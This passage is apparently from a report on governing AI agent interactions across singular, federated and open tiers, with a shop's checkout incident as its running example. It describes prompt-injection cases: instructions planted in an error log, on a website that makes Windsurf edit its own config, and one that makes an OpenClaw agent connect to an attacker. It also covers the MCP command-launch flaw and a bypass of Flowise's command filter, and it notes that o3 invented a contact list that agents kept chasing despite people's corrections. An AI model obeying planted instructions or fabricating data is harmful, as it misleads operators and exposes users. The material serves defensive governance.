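Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from an intermediary such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority, and neither side can assume the other has agreed to anything.

| Tier | What the operator can do alone | What needs partners | What needs public infrastructure |
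|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Set message formats and permissions, keep logs, test the whole system, shut it down | Little, apart from help from the model's vendor | Little |
| Federated | Limit its own agents' tools, data and spending; require human approval | Agreed definitions, joint tests, linked logs, cancellation periods, a way to settle disputes | Little, if the partners build a shared identity system |
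| Open | Keep tasks narrow, set hard limits, treat every outside agent as possibly hostile | Sharing incident reports with others who adopt the same voluntary standards | Trusted issuers of agent identities, reputation systems that resist fake accounts, a way to halt failures across platforms |

A system can fail without an attacker even when one operator controls every agent. In mid-2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by a non-profit project, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with the list's name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have exposed the mistake, and a single operator can add such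 labels without asking anyone else.

In the federated tier, two companies can share a message format and still interpret a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer then needs the seller's cooperation or the marketplace's dispute process to get out of the deal. A cooling-off period would help only if the marketplace or both companies had agreed to one.

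Open environments have no reliable way to count participants. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers linked more than 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents each. One person can therefore produce dozens of favourable reviews from apparently separate agents. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists such fake identities and encourages agents to report bad experiences.

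### The checkout in each tier

If the shop runs its own diagnostic agent, the sentence planted in the error log can still mislead that agent, but the shop can inspect every step, replay the incident and stop both agents at once. It could reasonably let the agents restart a test copy of the payment service on their own, but require the engineer to approve any restart of the live one.

When the shop works with the outside specialist, it is in the federated tier, and the contract has to cover what the shop can no longer enforce. The contract should define "restart", since restarting servers one at a time is much less disruptive than restarting them all together. Before any live data moves, the companies can replay an old incident as a rehearsal, with a harmless instruction planted in it. The shop can replace customers' names with placeholders and keep the key to itself, because the specialist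 doesn't need the names to find a slow query. The specialist then gives advice, and the shop performs any restart.

Suppose the orchestrator searches a public registry and picks an unknown specialist agent with excellent ratings. The shop could safely ask it a general question, such as which settings often slow down a payment database, and treat the answer as untrusted. It shouldn't send logs or grant any access. Diagnosing the problem depends on the shop's own data, so the shop should refuse the connection for this job.

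### How a connection can change tier unnoticed

The specialist may pass part of the work to an agent it found in a public registry, so the last agent in the chain is in the open tier. An agent can also leave the agreed environment by following an address or joining a channel that someone else suggests. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, a planted instruction made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. A fixed list of permitted destinations prevents most such moves.

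Customers can bring in unknown agents too. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. A shop's checkout may therefore already serve agents the shop never chose to deal with. The card network's rules provide some common authority over the payment, but they don't cover an agent that questions the shop's customer-service chatbot.

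Refusing outside agents would not make the shop unusual. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents internally or gave customer-facing agents very narrow tasks, and few deliberately connected agents to each other.

### The local-launch flaw in MCP

The tiers assume that a company can trust the software that carries its messages. An MCP server can run remotely or on the user's own machine. To start a local server, the client runs a command from its configuration and exchanges text with the program through standard input and output (STDIO). In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that Anthropic's official MCP software runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the software returns an error, but only after running it.

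Running commands from a configuration is dangerous when a product lets outsiders influence that configuration. IBM's LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, accepted such commands from people who had not logged in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies on the public internet. In the coding program Windsurf, an instruction planted on a website could make the agent add a command to its own configuration file, and the command ran without another click.

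The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerable products, three of which had patches when the report appeared. The figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are weaker evidence, because a copy is exposed only if untrusted text can reach the launch command. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite also considers the finding narrower than the headline.

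According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, described the launch method as a secure default and left developers to check inputs. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reports similar replies from Microsoft and LangChain, whose software builds on MCP. Anthropic later added a warning to its security guidance to use STDIO adapters with caution, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*.

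The security company ARMO defended the design, arguing that launching a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. That argument is fair when a developer picks a program for her own machine, but much less convincing when a hosted product lets customers fill in the launch command.

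OX Security proposed that the official software should accept only commands the developer has listed in advance, or require a setting whose name makes clear that any command can run. The setting would not stop a careless developer, but reviewers could search for it. The list would need to restrict arguments as well as command names. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, and the researchers got past its filter by putting their own command in the arguments of a permitted one. The shop should specify the exact arguments for each command and keep the file where its agents can't edit it.

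### Whether common standards make agents safer

Critics of standardization argue that the MCP case shows how one design decision can spread a weakness to every product built on it. Supporters answer that researchers can review a shared protocol for everyone who uses it, as Lotfi and colleagues did with A2A, while few outsiders ever see a custom connection between two companies. A shared protocol also means that one repair can reach many users, and common record formats let investigators combine logs from different companies.

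Companies that avoid a shared standard can still have the same weaknesses. The five organisations that repaired request-forgery flaws in their MCP servers had made much the same mistake in separate products. Different companies' agents may also make the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

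An example with invented numbers shows why reasonable people can still disagree. Suppose 1,000 companies use custom connections, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. A shared protocol would replace those separate risks with a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all the companies at once.

Custom connections: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 breaches a year on average

Shared protocol: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 breaches a year on average

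The shared protocol cuts each company's annual risk of a breach from 5% to 1%, so a single company should prefer it. But about once a century, all 1,000 companies would be breached at once, and an insurer or a bank regulator might prefer 50 separate breaches every year.

Three measurements would help replace the invented numbers. Testers could spend equal effort on standard and custom connections and compare the serious flaws they find. OX Security tested only products that use MCP, so its results can't show whether custom software would have done better. Researchers could also measure how long a repair takes to reach most running copies, since a released fix may not protect every system right away. The September fix to MCP's Python software did nothing for some automated logins until developers changed a setting. Researchers could also use incident reports to measure how much of the total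 loss comes from flaws that hit many companies at once.

Until such data exist, the MCP case is better evidence against unsafe defaults than against standards. The official software spread the weakness, and only a change to that software could bring a safer default to every new project.

### Who can change the protocols

A2A and MCP are both now in the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, and their maintainers decide what the specifications require. Outsiders can report gaps and propose text, as the people who found several flaws have done.

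The IETF controls some of the standards that A2A and MCP build on, including OAuth. It can coordinate with those projects but "cannot direct" them, according to the slides for its July session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026). In the request for that session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the plan for keeping the work aligned relied on people who take part in both the IETF and the outside projects.

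Government bodies have less direct influence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't edit either protocol. Its guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies, but government buyers and regulators can require companies to follow it. Governments could also pay for what no company has a reason to build alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise a trusted issuer of agent identities, and report that none has taken this on.

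### The July 2026 vote at the IETF

On 23 July, an IETF session in Vienna considered whether to form agentproto, a working group on agent communication. The proposed charter included a protocol for maintaining sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework showing how the protocol would fit with existing standards for identity, login and transport. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands.

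| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form, based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The people in the room clearly wanted a group, but not the one proposed. Far fewer people offered to implement the protocols than to write about them, which is a poor sign for early adoption.

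Several speakers wanted the group to take on a narrower scope. Ted Hardie suggested concentrating on how parties that don't fully trust each other pass context between them. Brian Trammell wanted only the minimum that agents need beyond existing protocols, and suggested that the group could define what a context identifier means in A2A. If that definition covered who owns a context, it could help close the gap that lets one client enter another's conversation. Stephen Farrell preferred to wait, because nobody had yet shown that agents can safely pass on complicated authorization information.

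Others wanted the charter to cover more. It excluded the security of agents' behaviour, but Altanai Bisht argued that the protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that login credentials expire, so an audit may need a lasting record of who owned an agent. Pamela Dingle warned that sessions are easy to start and hard to revoke.

The chairs took the scope back to the mailing list for revision. A contributor from MCP had already proposed a change to the charter. IETF participants met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The July vote did not create a working group or a standard, so a company should check agentproto's status on the IETF's public site before planning around this work.

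### What to require before connecting

The tier determines what a company can enforce, but whether a connection is acceptable also depends on the job. A wrong answer about delivery times does little harm, a mistaken order may be expensive but recoverable, and a leak of customer data can't be undone. The company should therefore classify each action by the worst result that its agent's permissions allow, not by what the agent usually does.

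If the parts of a chain fall into different tiers, the company should use the column for the least governed part that can see its data or influence the action. The specialist's advice about the live payment service belongs in the bottom row of the middle column. If the specialist passes the logs to an unknown agent, the job moves one column to the right.

| Worst likely result of an error | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
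|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse | Require fixed message formats, logs and spending limits. Refuse if no named person owns the agent. | Also require a verified partner and agreed definitions. Refuse if the partner won't accept the rules. | Send no confidential data and grant no access. Treat answers as untrusted text. Refuse if the job needs more than that. |
| Costly but recoverable | Require tests of the whole system and a working way to undo actions. Refuse if either is missing. | Require narrow permissions, a joint test, linked records and a cancellation period. Refuse if the partner won't disclose its subcontractors. | Connect only through an intermediary with enforceable rules, such as a card network, and only for what those rules cover. Otherwise refuse. |
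| Severe or irreversible | Require approval from a person who has independent evidence, and a rehearsed shutdown. Refuse if nobody can review the action in time. | Accept advice only, send the minimum data, and carry out the action in-house after approval. Refuse any request for direct access. | Refuse. |
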